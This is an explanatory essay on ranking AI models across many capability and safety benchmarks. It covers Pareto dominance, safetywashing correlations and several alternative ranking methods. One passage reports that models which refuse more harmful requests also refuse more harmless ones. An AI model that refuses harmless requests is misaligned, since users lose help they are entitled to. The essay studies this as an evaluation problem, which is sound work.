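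Such a requirement takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that its rate of severe failures is below 0.2%, a model has to complete about 1,500 trials without a severe failure. W, whose true rate is half the limit, would do so only 22% of the time. A longer test that tolerates a few failures would pass W more reliably. The limit also excludes a model just above it but lets one just below it compete on equal terms with a model that never fails severely. When those last two models are compared, severe failures would move A away from ½ by no more than about 0.001, so the evaluator still needs to compare severe failures separately among the models that pass.

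## What changes as more benchmarks are added?

Comparing severe failures separately adds a criterion, and every added criterion makes Pareto dominance rarer. A longer suite gives developers more chances to find a benchmark that suits their model, but a short one may miss important abilities and failures.

### How quickly dominance disappears

Suppose a model's rank on one benchmark is unrelated to its rank on any other, and no scores tie. The first of two models then does better on all m benchmarks with probability (1/2)^m, and so does the second. The chance that one of them dominates the other is therefore

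2 × (1/2)^m = 2^(1 − m)

For a larger group, let N(n, m) be the expected number of non-dominated models among n models on m benchmarks. It follows a recursion:

N(n, m) = N(n − 1, m) + N(n, m − 1)/n

with N(n, 1) = N(1, m) = 1. To see why, take the model that comes last on the final benchmark. It can't dominate any other model, so the other n − 1 have N(n − 1, m) non-dominated models among them, with or without it. The last-placed model is itself non-dominated only if no other model beats it on all of the remaining m − 1 benchmarks. Its place on those is random, so the chance of that is N(n, m − 1)/n.

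| Benchmarks | Chance that one of two models dominates | Non-dominated models out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 25% | 5.1 |
| 5 | 6% | 8.1 |
| 7 | 1.6% | 9.4 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 9.9 |

*Maxima in Hypercubes* (Bai, Devroye and colleagues, 2005) traces the study of this number back to Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel. It also gives an approximation for large n, (ln n)^(m − 1)/(m − 1)!, but this is inaccurate for small groups, giving 2.7 instead of 5.1 for ten models on three benchmarks.

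Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, show that dominance among n models almost disappears once the number of benchmarks, m, exceeds about 2.885 × ln n, which equals 2 log₂ n. This threshold is between six and seven benchmarks for ten models and about 13 for a hundred. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of models, and in each pair the first model dominates the second with probability (1/2)^m, so the expected number of dominance relations falls to about one at the threshold. Doubling the number of models raises the threshold by only two benchmarks.

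Real benchmarks are related, but the recursion can still give a fairly close estimate. For the leaderboard that Javaloy and colleagues studied, with 2,148 models and seven criteria, it predicts about 660 non-dominated models, while they found 487.

### The joint value shrinks too

If a model has an A of 0.7 against its rival on every benchmark, the per-benchmark rule ranks it higher however many benchmarks there are, but its joint value shrinks as benchmarks are added. The figures below use the product formula for independent benchmarks.

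| Benchmarks | First model dominates | Second model dominates | Neither | Joint value d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.027 | 0.630 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.002 | 0.830 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.000006 | 0.972 | 0.03 |

On ten benchmarks, the better model dominates nearly 4,800 times as often as the other, even though its joint value is only 0.03. Joint values therefore can't be compared between suites with different numbers of benchmarks.

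### When safety scores follow capability

Dominance is more common when the same models tend to do well on every benchmark. Suppose scores are normally distributed and half the variance on each benchmark comes from a general ability that all the benchmarks share, so the correlation between any two benchmarks is 0.5. The difference between two models on benchmark i is G + Eᵢ, where G is the gap in general ability and Eᵢ is specific to that benchmark. The first model wins on all m benchmarks if every Eᵢ is greater than −G. Since −G has the same distribution as each Eᵢ, all m + 1 values are equally likely to be the smallest, and the probability that −G is the smallest is 1/(m + 1). Either model can dominate, so the chance that one of them does is 2/(m + 1). That is 50% for three benchmarks, 33% for five and 18% for ten, compared with 25%, 6% and 0.2% for unrelated benchmarks.

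Safety scores follow capability more closely on some benchmarks than on others. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave 26 chat models a capability score based on the main pattern in the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and results on various safety benchmarks, scored so that higher meant safer. About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability.

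If scores are normally distributed, each correlation implies a chance of ½ + arcsin(r)/π that one of two models leads on both capability and safety. Here, r = 2 sin(πρ/6) is the ordinary correlation calculated from the rank correlation ρ.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Rank correlation with capability | Pairs in which one model leads on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 81% |
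| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 | 61% |
| TAP | Resists prompts written by an attacking model | −0.43 | 35% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | 26% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | 15% |

A suite of capability tests plus ETHICS and TruthfulQA would thus rank most pairs of models, but largely by capability. Ren and colleagues warn that developers could present ordinary capability gains on such benchmarks as progress on safety. The scores may still matter to users, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more useful whatever the reason. But scores that mostly track capability add little evidence that the leading model is safer in other ways.

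WMDP can cause the opposite problem. If a suite treats biological knowledge as a capability on one benchmark and as a hazard on WMDP, one model will rarely dominate another, because almost any gain on one benchmark is a loss on the other.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks because the scores bunched together and four because the results depended on how models formatted their answers. Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks ranked the models similarly, even when they were meant to measure different abilities. Rankings from safety benchmarks often differed, including among benchmarks meant to measure the same property. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative.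 Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a suite that penalizes both answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones will leave many pairs of models unranked.

Some safety benchmarks appear to measure something other than safety. BBQ includes questions about ambiguous social situations, such as which of two people at a gym is strong, and the right answer is often that the text doesn't give enough information. A model can get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model. In a Pareto comparison, a benchmark like this would count as a safety criterion while mostly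 rewarding better reasoning.

Desai and colleagues found similar patterns in models released before and after October 2024. Correlations from only a few models are much less reliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, models that act by using software tools. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless agent behaviour seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

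### Counting the same thing twice

An exact duplicate of a benchmark has no effect on the per-benchmark rule, because a model that meets a condition once also meets it twice. Averages, by contrast, give the duplicated benchmark double weight. So does the joint rule if the evaluator multiplies the A values or runs the duplicate separately. (A literal copy of a score within each run changes nothing, since a run that is ahead on the original is ahead on the copy.)

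For example, suppose model X has an A of 0.70 against model Y on a capability test and 0.35 on a safety test.

| | One safety test | Safety test counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Average A | 0.525, X ahead | 0.467, Y ahead |
| Joint value | 0.05, X ahead | −0.04, Y ahead |
| Per-benchmark rule | Unranked | Unranked |

Most duplicates are only near-duplicates, though, and these do affect the per-benchmark rule. Suppose five tests of the same ability each have a 90% chance of putting the better model ahead, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five do so is only 59%, so the four redundant tests make noise more likely to block a deserved ranking. Pooling the five into one objective avoids this.

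Near-duplicate benchmarks aren't always easy to recognise from their names. Desai and colleagues found that gender-bias scores resembled racial-bias scores from the same benchmark more than they resembled gender-bias scores from other benchmarks. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. Tests scored by an AI judge mostly formed their own group. An evaluator who adds several judge-scored benchmarks may therefore be counting the same judge's preferences several times.

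### How one benchmark can free a model

Under the per-benchmark rule without a tie band, a new benchmark can break a dominance relation but can't reverse one. It can create one only between models that tied on every earlier benchmark. Developers can therefore improve a model's position simply by adding a benchmark on which it beats every model that dominates it.

If three rivals dominate a model and a new benchmark is unrelated to the old ones, the model has a one-in-four chance of beating all three on it and no longer being dominated. A developer who tries ten unrelated benchmarks has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of finding at least one where this happens. Escaping dominance is even easier on longer suites. Ilienko and Jin's results imply that near their threshold, a dominated model almost always has only one rival above it, so adding a single unrelated benchmark ends the dominance half the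 time.

The results that Wang and colleagues published for 18 models show how this works in practice. The three main safety scores were:

- R-Judge specificity, the share of harmless agent records that a model correctly judges to be harmless.
- InjecAgent robustness, the share of attacks hidden in an agent's data that fail.
- AgentHarm safety, which is higher the less of a harmful task the model completes.

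Seven models are non-dominated on these three scores, very close to the 6.9 that the recursion predicts for unrelated benchmarks. A fourth score could be the science test GPQA or balanced accuracy, a second way of scoring R-Judge that also counts how often a model recognises harmful records.

| Criteria | Non-dominated models | Newly freed |
|---|---|---|
| Three safety scores | 7 | |
| With GPQA | 8 | Llama-3.1-70B |
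| With balanced accuracy | 9 | Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V3 |
| With both | 11 | The same two, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini |

Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini become non-dominated only when both GPQA and balanced accuracy are added as criteria, because o3-mini dominates them without balanced accuracy and Nova-Lite dominates them without GPQA. Adding balanced accuracy requires no new test items.

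Removing a criterion can also change the front. Of the seven models in the original front, only o3-mini stays there no matter which of the three safety scores is left out. Llama-3.1-8B is there only because of AgentHarm, where it has the best score (0.89), although it correctly recognises only 4% of harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish refusing a harmful task from failing at it, so a weak model can look safe.

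A model that ranks first on any benchmark without a tie is always in the Pareto front, so a badly designed score can put a useless model there. For example, if R-Judge were scored by specificity, a model that called every record harmless would get a perfect 1, and no other model could dominate it. R-Judge's official score, F1, has the opposite weakness, since a model that calls every record unsafe scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

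Even sensible benchmarks on one subject can disagree about which model is best. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on 15 models. Seven different models came first on at least one test, so the Pareto front across all nine tests would contain at least seven models, barring ties. The developer of any of those seven could truthfully report a first place in "persuasion" by choosing which test to cite. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. The mean rank correlation between the eight more reliable tests was only 0.25. Part of the disagreement arose because some models refused tasks, mostly ones involving manipulation, and scored zero for refusing.

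A tie band gives new benchmarks more influence over the Pareto front, because a single new result can separate models that tie on the old ones. In PerfArena, peak memory alone removed Claude Opus 5.5 from one of the fronts. With a tie band, a developer can therefore use a favourable benchmark to remove a rival from the front as well as to get its own model onto it.

### Lower on every benchmark, yet more capable

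A model that dominates on a suite of benchmarks may not dominate on abilities the suite leaves out. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) represents a model's capabilities as a solid shape in a space with many dimensions, where each benchmark measures the shape from one direction. Wang argues that one model can score lower than another on every benchmark and still have the larger capability profile, measured by the shape's volume.

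The argument assumes that the shapes are convex (without dents or holes) and symmetric about a centre, and that scores change almost linearly with capability. It also requires the benchmarks to cover at least three independent directions. The proof relies on the solution to Shephard's problem in geometry, which Petty and Schneider found in 1967. They showed that in three or more dimensions, one convex solid can cast a smaller shadow than another in every direction and still have a larger volume.

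However, Shephard's problem concerns the areas of shadows, while Wang models a benchmark as measuring a shape's width. The result doesn't carry over to widths, because if one symmetric convex shape is narrower than another in every direction, it fits inside the other and must be smaller.

The conclusion still holds for real suites, for the simpler reason that they measure only some directions. For example, a circle with a diameter of 2 beats a square with sides of 1.98 if one benchmark measures width and the other measures height. But the square has the larger area, 3.92 compared with 3.14, because it extends further along its diagonals, which neither benchmark measures. Volume is also only one way to define "more capable", and a buyer may care about a single direction instead.

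Wang's data suggest that benchmark suites leave many directions unmeasured. A suite's "effective dimension" is k²/Σλᵢ², where k is the number of benchmarks and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix. It equals k if the benchmarks are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. For 12 common capability benchmarks, it was 2.1 across 295 models and 4.8 among the better half of those models. For a more varied set of 31 benchmarks, it was only 7.1. When Wang split the 12 benchmarks into two random halves 500 times, the halves ranked different models first in 92% of the splits.

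A benchmark that measures something new therefore improves coverage, but it is also more likely than a redundant one to break a dominance relation and make the ranking less complete. Wang found that seven well-chosen benchmarks captured 90% of the variation across all 12 capability tests, so an evaluator could drop some redundant tests and lose little information. This may not hold for safety benchmarks, which Wang expects to fit the linear model less well. A test that adds little to the overall variation may also be the only one that detects a rare, severe failure.

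## How do other ways of ranking without a common scale compare?

On a suite of many benchmarks, Pareto dominance leaves most pairs of models unranked, whether applied to scores or to A values. Several other methods also work without an agreed way to convert minutes into percentages. Some add an assumption to produce a complete ranking, while others leave the ranking incomplete but extract more information from the data.

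### Averaging the wins

The simplest method is the mean win rate. It averages a model's A against every other model on each benchmark, then averages these figures over the benchmarks and sorts the models by the result. This is a Borda count with the benchmarks as voters. In a Borda count, a candidate earns a point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower.

For the models P, Q and R from the earlier example, the win rates are:

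| | Capability | Harmful requests | Misleading users | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.775 | 0.65 | 0.475 | **0.63** |
| R | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.625 | **0.46** |
| Q | 0.325 | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.41** |

P comes first because its lead on the first two benchmarks makes up for misleading users more often than R does.

Mean win rate gives each model one number, so the ranking can't contain a cycle, but it can contradict a direct comparison. In the earlier example of a cycle on a five-point rating scale, the model that always gets a 3 has the highest mean win rate (0.55), but the second-place model (0.51) beats it 60% of the time. The order of two models can also depend on a third, as when adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus below two rivals.

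Mean win rates ignore the size of differences. *ScoringBench* ranks models by their average rank over 101 datasets, which gives the same order as the mean win rate. The first and third models have average ranks of 8.72 and 11.08, even though the effect size between them is negligible. The paper also ranks models by z-score, which uses magnitudes, and the two rankings still agree closely, with an average correlation of about 0.97. But all 101 datasets involve predicting a number from a table, and agreement could be weaker on a suite where some models fail rarely but badly.

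Bradley-Terry ratings, as in PerfArena, turn the same wins into one strength per model. The strengths are fitted so that each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair has met equally often, the ratings therefore rank the models in the same order as mean win rate.

Averaged over the three benchmarks, A is 0.65 for P against Q, 0.617 for P against R, and 0.467 for Q against R. The fitted strengths are 1.85 for P, 1.15 for R and 1 for Q, and they reproduce all three averages to within 0.001. Ratings are most useful when some pairs of models haven't been compared directly. Without the comparison of P with R, the other two results would imply odds of 1.857 × 0.875 = 1.625 for P over R, or an A of 0.62, close to the observed 0.617.

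This method also assumes that one number per model explains every result. If three models beat one another in a circle, each with an A of 0.56, they get equal strengths, which don't show the cycle. Even when the strengths fit the averages well, a model with a higher strength may not be better on every benchmark. For example, the strengths above don't show that P misleads users more than R.

### Finding the front from people's votes

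One can keep that information by estimating win rates separately for each criterion and applying Pareto dominance to them. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, do this for arenas (voting sites such as Chatbot Arena). They prove that on each criterion, the models' average chances of winning follow the same order as their Bradley-Terry strengths, so one can find the Pareto front from win rates without fitting strengths. The proof assumes only that the chance of winning rises with the difference in strength.

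Their method saves votes by concentrating on the undecided models:

1. Pair every undecided model with random opponents on each criterion, and record how often it wins.
2. Work out how clearly each model belongs inside or outside the front. A model is clearly outside if some rival leads it by a wide margin on every criterion.
3. Settle the clearest case if its margin is large enough to rule out chance, then repeat with the remaining models.
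4. When no further case is clear, collect more votes, bringing the total per model and criterion to roughly four times what it was, and return to step 2.

Opponents always come from the full original set, so a win rate keeps the same meaning after some models drop out. If the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, the method finds the correct front with a probability the evaluator chooses in advance, such as 95%. It drops a model only if a rival is strictly better on every criterion.

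Shan and colleagues tested their method on logged votes from three arenas, running each test 100 times. All the methods they compared found the right Pareto front every time, but theirs needed the fewest votes. A Bradley-Terry fit with evenly spread votes needed 1.2 to 18 times as many. The logged votes defined the right front and also supplied the votes for the tests, so the experiment measured how efficiently the methods find that front, not whether it reflects real quality.

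The guarantee requires many votes. With the default settings, 35 models and five criteria, settling a model's status by a 10-point gap in win rate takes about 26,000 votes on each criterion. The largest log contained 73,135 votes in total after the researchers left out draws and cases where the voter disliked both answers.

The Pareto fronts were small. On search questions, five of eight models were non-dominated on nine criteria, compared with an expected 7.9 if the criteria were unrelated. Voters seem to prefer mostly the same models on every topic, so criteria based on votes may be less independent than they appear from their names.

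The same idea works with A values. In the table above, P has a higher win rate than Q in all three columns, so it dominates Q. R is ahead of P in one column and ahead of Q in two, but behind each of them elsewhere, so R neither dominates nor is dominated. The front is P and R, the same as under the per-benchmark rule. This variant can't produce cycles because each model has one number per benchmark, but the other models in the comparison now affect the result.

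### Ranks weighted by preference

COPA, the method of Javaloy and colleagues, gives a complete order that depends on the user's preferences. It first replaces each score with a relative rank, which is the share of models in the set with a better score. The best model on a benchmark gets 0, and the median model about 0.5. COPA then combines the relative ranks u₁, …, uₖ into

(|w₁u₁|ᵖ + … + |wₖuₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

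and picks the model with the lowest result. The user chooses the weights w and the exponent p. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, being in the top 25% on the first benchmark is worth as much as being in the top 75% on the second. With p = 1 and equal weights, COPA gives the average rank, so its order matches the mean win rate. A larger p penalises a single bad result more heavily, and with p = ∞ only the worst weighted rank counts.

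The relative ranks depend on which models are in the set. Take the two models from the start, X (300 minutes, 4% violations) and Y (100 minutes, 1%), and add a third model, Z. The table gives the sum of the two relative ranks, where lower is better.

| Z's results | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes, 2% | 0.67 | 0.33 | Y |
| 20 minutes, 40% | 0.33 | 0.33 | Tie |
| 200 minutes, 40% | 0.33 | 0.67 | X |

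X's lead over Y on a benchmark counts for more when other models score between them. Extreme scores have no special influence, which is an improvement on min-max normalisation: a model Z with 5% violations would have the same effect as one with 40%. But a developer could give its best benchmark more weight by releasing several models that score just below its main model there.

Javaloy and colleagues treat the models as a random sample from a larger population. Under that assumption, the standard error of a relative rank near the middle is about 0.16 with ten models and 0.01 with their 2,148 models, so a model's relative rank in a small sample is only a rough estimate of its rank in the population.

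On that leaderboard of 2,148 language models, they compared four ways of giving equal importance to average performance and carbon emissions. SAW and AHP are older methods from decision research.

| Method | Base of the chosen model | Average score | CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the raw values | Qwen2.5-32B | 43.5 (top 1%) | 3.53 kg (top 87%) |
| SAW | GPT-2 | 6.0 (top 91%) | 0.04 kg (top 0.05%) |
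| AHP | Falcon3-7B | 34.9 (top 7%) | 0.62 kg (top 21%) |
| COPA | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 (top 17%) | 0.60 kg (top 18%) |

COPA's choice scores 5.6 points lower than AHP's and cuts emissions by less than 0.02 kg of CO₂. It looks more balanced than the first two choices only because many models emit close to 0.6 kg, so a tiny reduction improves its rank noticeably. Javaloy and colleagues warn that relative ranks don't reflect the size of such differences and advise users to check the original scores before deciding.

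### Letting large gaps count for more

BenchRank uses the size of differences on every metric. Lee, Jeong and Kang (2026), in *PhysicsBench*, developed it to rank 66 AI models that generate engineering designs or predict their physical behaviour. For each dataset, it has four steps:

1. Give each metric the weight 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the sum of its absolute rank correlations with the other metrics.
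2. Set a threshold for each metric so that about 60% of the differences between models exceed it. Treat smaller differences as ties.
3. For each pair of models, divide each remaining difference by its threshold to get z. Add up weight × log(1 + z²) over the metrics that the first model wins, and subtract the same for those it loses. Draw an arrow from the overall loser to the winner, weighted by the net margin.
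4. Run PageRank, an algorithm originally used to rank web pages, on the resulting graph. A model scores well if it beats models that themselves score well.

Dividing by the threshold removes the units. The logarithm limits the effect of very large differences, so a gap of ten thresholds counts about 6.7 times as much as a gap of one. The arrows can form a cycle, but PageRank still orders all the models by giving each one a number. The ranking also respects Pareto dominance. A model that is at least as good as another on every metric receives at least as much weight from every rival, so it can't rank lower.

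The weights in the first step handle duplicates well, since two identical metrics that are unrelated to the rest get a weight of ½ each and together count as one. However, BenchRank ignores the sign of a correlation, which could cause problems on a safety suite. The WMDP test of hazardous biological knowledge has a rank correlation of −0.88 with capability. In a suite of just WMDP and one capability benchmark, both would get a weight of 0.53, as if they measured nearly the same thing, although models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other.

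The thresholds depend on which models are in the set, and about 60% of differences count even if all the models are nearly identical. Treating scores as tied when the difference between them is too small to matter to users would avoid this.

BenchRank can also rank a model first despite a serious failure. It takes the geometric mean of a model's scores over the datasets, and these scores range from 100 for the top model on a dataset down to a minimum between 32 and 40. A model with two first places and one last place at 35 would get (100 × 100 × 35)^(1/3) ≈ 70, ahead of a model that scores 65 on every dataset.

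Something similar happened with DeepSDF, which generates three-dimensional shapes. When trained on the least data, it failed on the car dataset, one of three. Its average distance from real shapes was 78, compared with 18 for its rival PointFlow. BenchRank still put DeepSDF first because it did better on the other metrics. Lee and colleagues present this as a case where one headline metric and the full set give different rankings, but they had no outside standard to show which was right.

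### Dominance on every reasonable scale

The GSD-front uses magnitudes only where they are meaningful. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, base it on "generalized stochastic dominance":

1. Label each metric cardinal if differences between its scores are meaningful, or ordinal if only their order is.
2. Consider every value function that fits these labels. A value function gives each row of scores one overall value. Better scores must get a higher value, and a larger gain on the cardinal metrics must add at least as much value as a smaller one, provided the ordinal changes don't count against it.
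3. Say that one model dominates another if its average value over all the datasets is at least as high under every such function.
4. Put a model in the front if no other model strictly dominates it.

Some of these functions put almost all the weight on a single metric. To dominate a rival, a model must therefore have at least as high a mean on every cardinal metric and stochastically dominate the rival on every ordinal one, so a lead in capability can't make up for a worse safety result.

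In an example from the paper, two classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) run on four datasets, with accuracy measured on a cardinal scale and speed on an ordinal one.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| Second classifier | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

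Neither classifier wins on every dataset, so neither dominates in a dataset-by-dataset Pareto comparison. But if we reverse the order of the second row, each of its results is at least as good as the one above it, and 0.99 is higher than 0.96. The second classifier therefore has at least as high an average under every value function. It also ranks higher under the per-benchmark rule, with an A of 0.53 for accuracy and 0.5 for speed. Both conclusions assume that the datasets are interchangeable, which would be wrong for someone who only cares about the fourth dataset.

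Jansen and colleagues compared seven classification methods on 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and prediction time, treating the two times as ordinal. The ordinary Pareto front contained all seven methods, while the GSD-front contained only three. When they also ignored the size of accuracy differences, they found no statistically significant results. So most of the GSD-front's advantage here comes from using the size of those differences.

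They also provide a significance test for whether a model belongs to the front. The test assumes that a rival dominates the model, and the model passes only if the data contradict this for every rival. A lack of data therefore keeps a model out, whereas in PerfArena it let GLM-5.3 Flash in. A support vector machine passed against four of its six rivals, and that result would have held even if 7 of the 80 datasets had been completely unrepresentative.

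*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) used the test to compare human writing with text that one language model generated using five different procedures for choosing each next word. The comparison covered 50 prompts and combined an automatic quality score (cardinal) with ratings (ordinal) by two of the paper's authors, who didn't know where each text came from. Human text passed against all five procedures, but the result could withstand at most one unrepresentative prompt. Passing means only that no procedure dominates human text, not that human text is better.

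The front depends slightly on which models are included. Adding a model can create a dominance relation between two others, but can't remove one, because its scores on a cardinal metric narrow the range of value functions that fit.

### Matching whole score vectors

The reversed row in the classifier example proves dominance by pairing up results. Center-outward q-dominance, the method of van der Laag and colleagues, does this systematically for score vectors that contain one score from every benchmark. With two benchmarks, it works like this:

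1. Draw a grid of points inside a circle, arranged in rings around the centre.
2. Assign each of a model's score vectors to one grid point, keeping the total squared distance as small as possible. Typical results end up near the centre and unusual ones near the edge.
3. Do the same for the other model on the same grid.
4. Compare the two vectors at each grid point. One model dominates at level q if its vector is at least as good on both benchmarks at every point up to the ring at radius q.

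If this holds for all rings, the model has strong stochastic dominance, so everyone who prefers higher scores should choose it. Every model uses the same grid, so the relation can't form a cycle at a given q.

Strong dominance accounts for how results on different benchmarks occur together. Suppose model S scores (0, 1) half the time and (1, 0) otherwise, while model T scores (0, 0) half the time and (1, 1) otherwise. A is 0.5 on each benchmark. Under the joint rule, each model dominates the other in half of the pairings, so d is 0. Both A-based rules therefore result in a tie. Strong dominance leaves the models unranked, which is correct because someone who needs both scores to be 1 in the same run would choose T, while someone who needs at least one 1 in every run would choose S.

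When no model dominates on all rings, van der Laag and colleagues lower q until some models dominate others. This leaves out the outer rings, which hold the most unusual results. At q = 0.95, the comparison excludes the least typical 5% of results, which on a safety benchmark may include the severe failures.

There are signs of the problem in their experiment with seven programs that tune machine learning models. On one task, the average rank was 1.97 for MIES and 3.11 for ParEGO, with lower ranks better, but a standard summary measure put the two programs almost level, at 0.0400 and 0.0399. MIES usually did better but was occasionally much worse, so the relaxed ranking favoured it for much the same reason that A would.

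The method also still depends partly on scale. Squared distances depend on units, so switching from minutes to days can change which vectors are paired. If one model is ahead at every grid point, that result is valid in any unit, but the method may produce it in one unit and not in another.

### The methods side by side

The table compares these methods with the two rules based on A. "Matched vectors" are sets of scores that belong together, such as all the results from one run of a suite.

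| Method | Size of differences | Order | Cycles | Influence of other models | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | Ignored | Complete | No | Yes | One score per model and benchmark |
| Bradley-Terry ratings | Ignored | Complete | No | Yes, unless the model fits exactly | Pairwise results, with gaps allowed |
| Pareto front from votes | Ignored | Incomplete | No | Yes, unless wins follow strength | Often thousands of votes per model and criterion |
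| COPA | Ignored | Complete, given the user's weights | No | Yes | One score per model and benchmark, preferably for many models |
| BenchRank | Used on every metric | Complete | Only between pairs, not in the final order | Yes | One score per model and metric |
| GSD-front | Used on cardinal metrics | Incomplete | No | Slight | Scores for all models on the same sample of datasets or prompts |
| q-dominance | Used only to match vectors | Incomplete, unless relaxed | No | None for a single pair | Many matched vectors |
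| Per-benchmark rule | Ignored | Incomplete | Rare, but more likely with a tie band | None | Several observations per model and benchmark |
| Joint rule | Ignored | Complete, except for ties and cycles | Possible | None | Matched vectors, or independent benchmarks |
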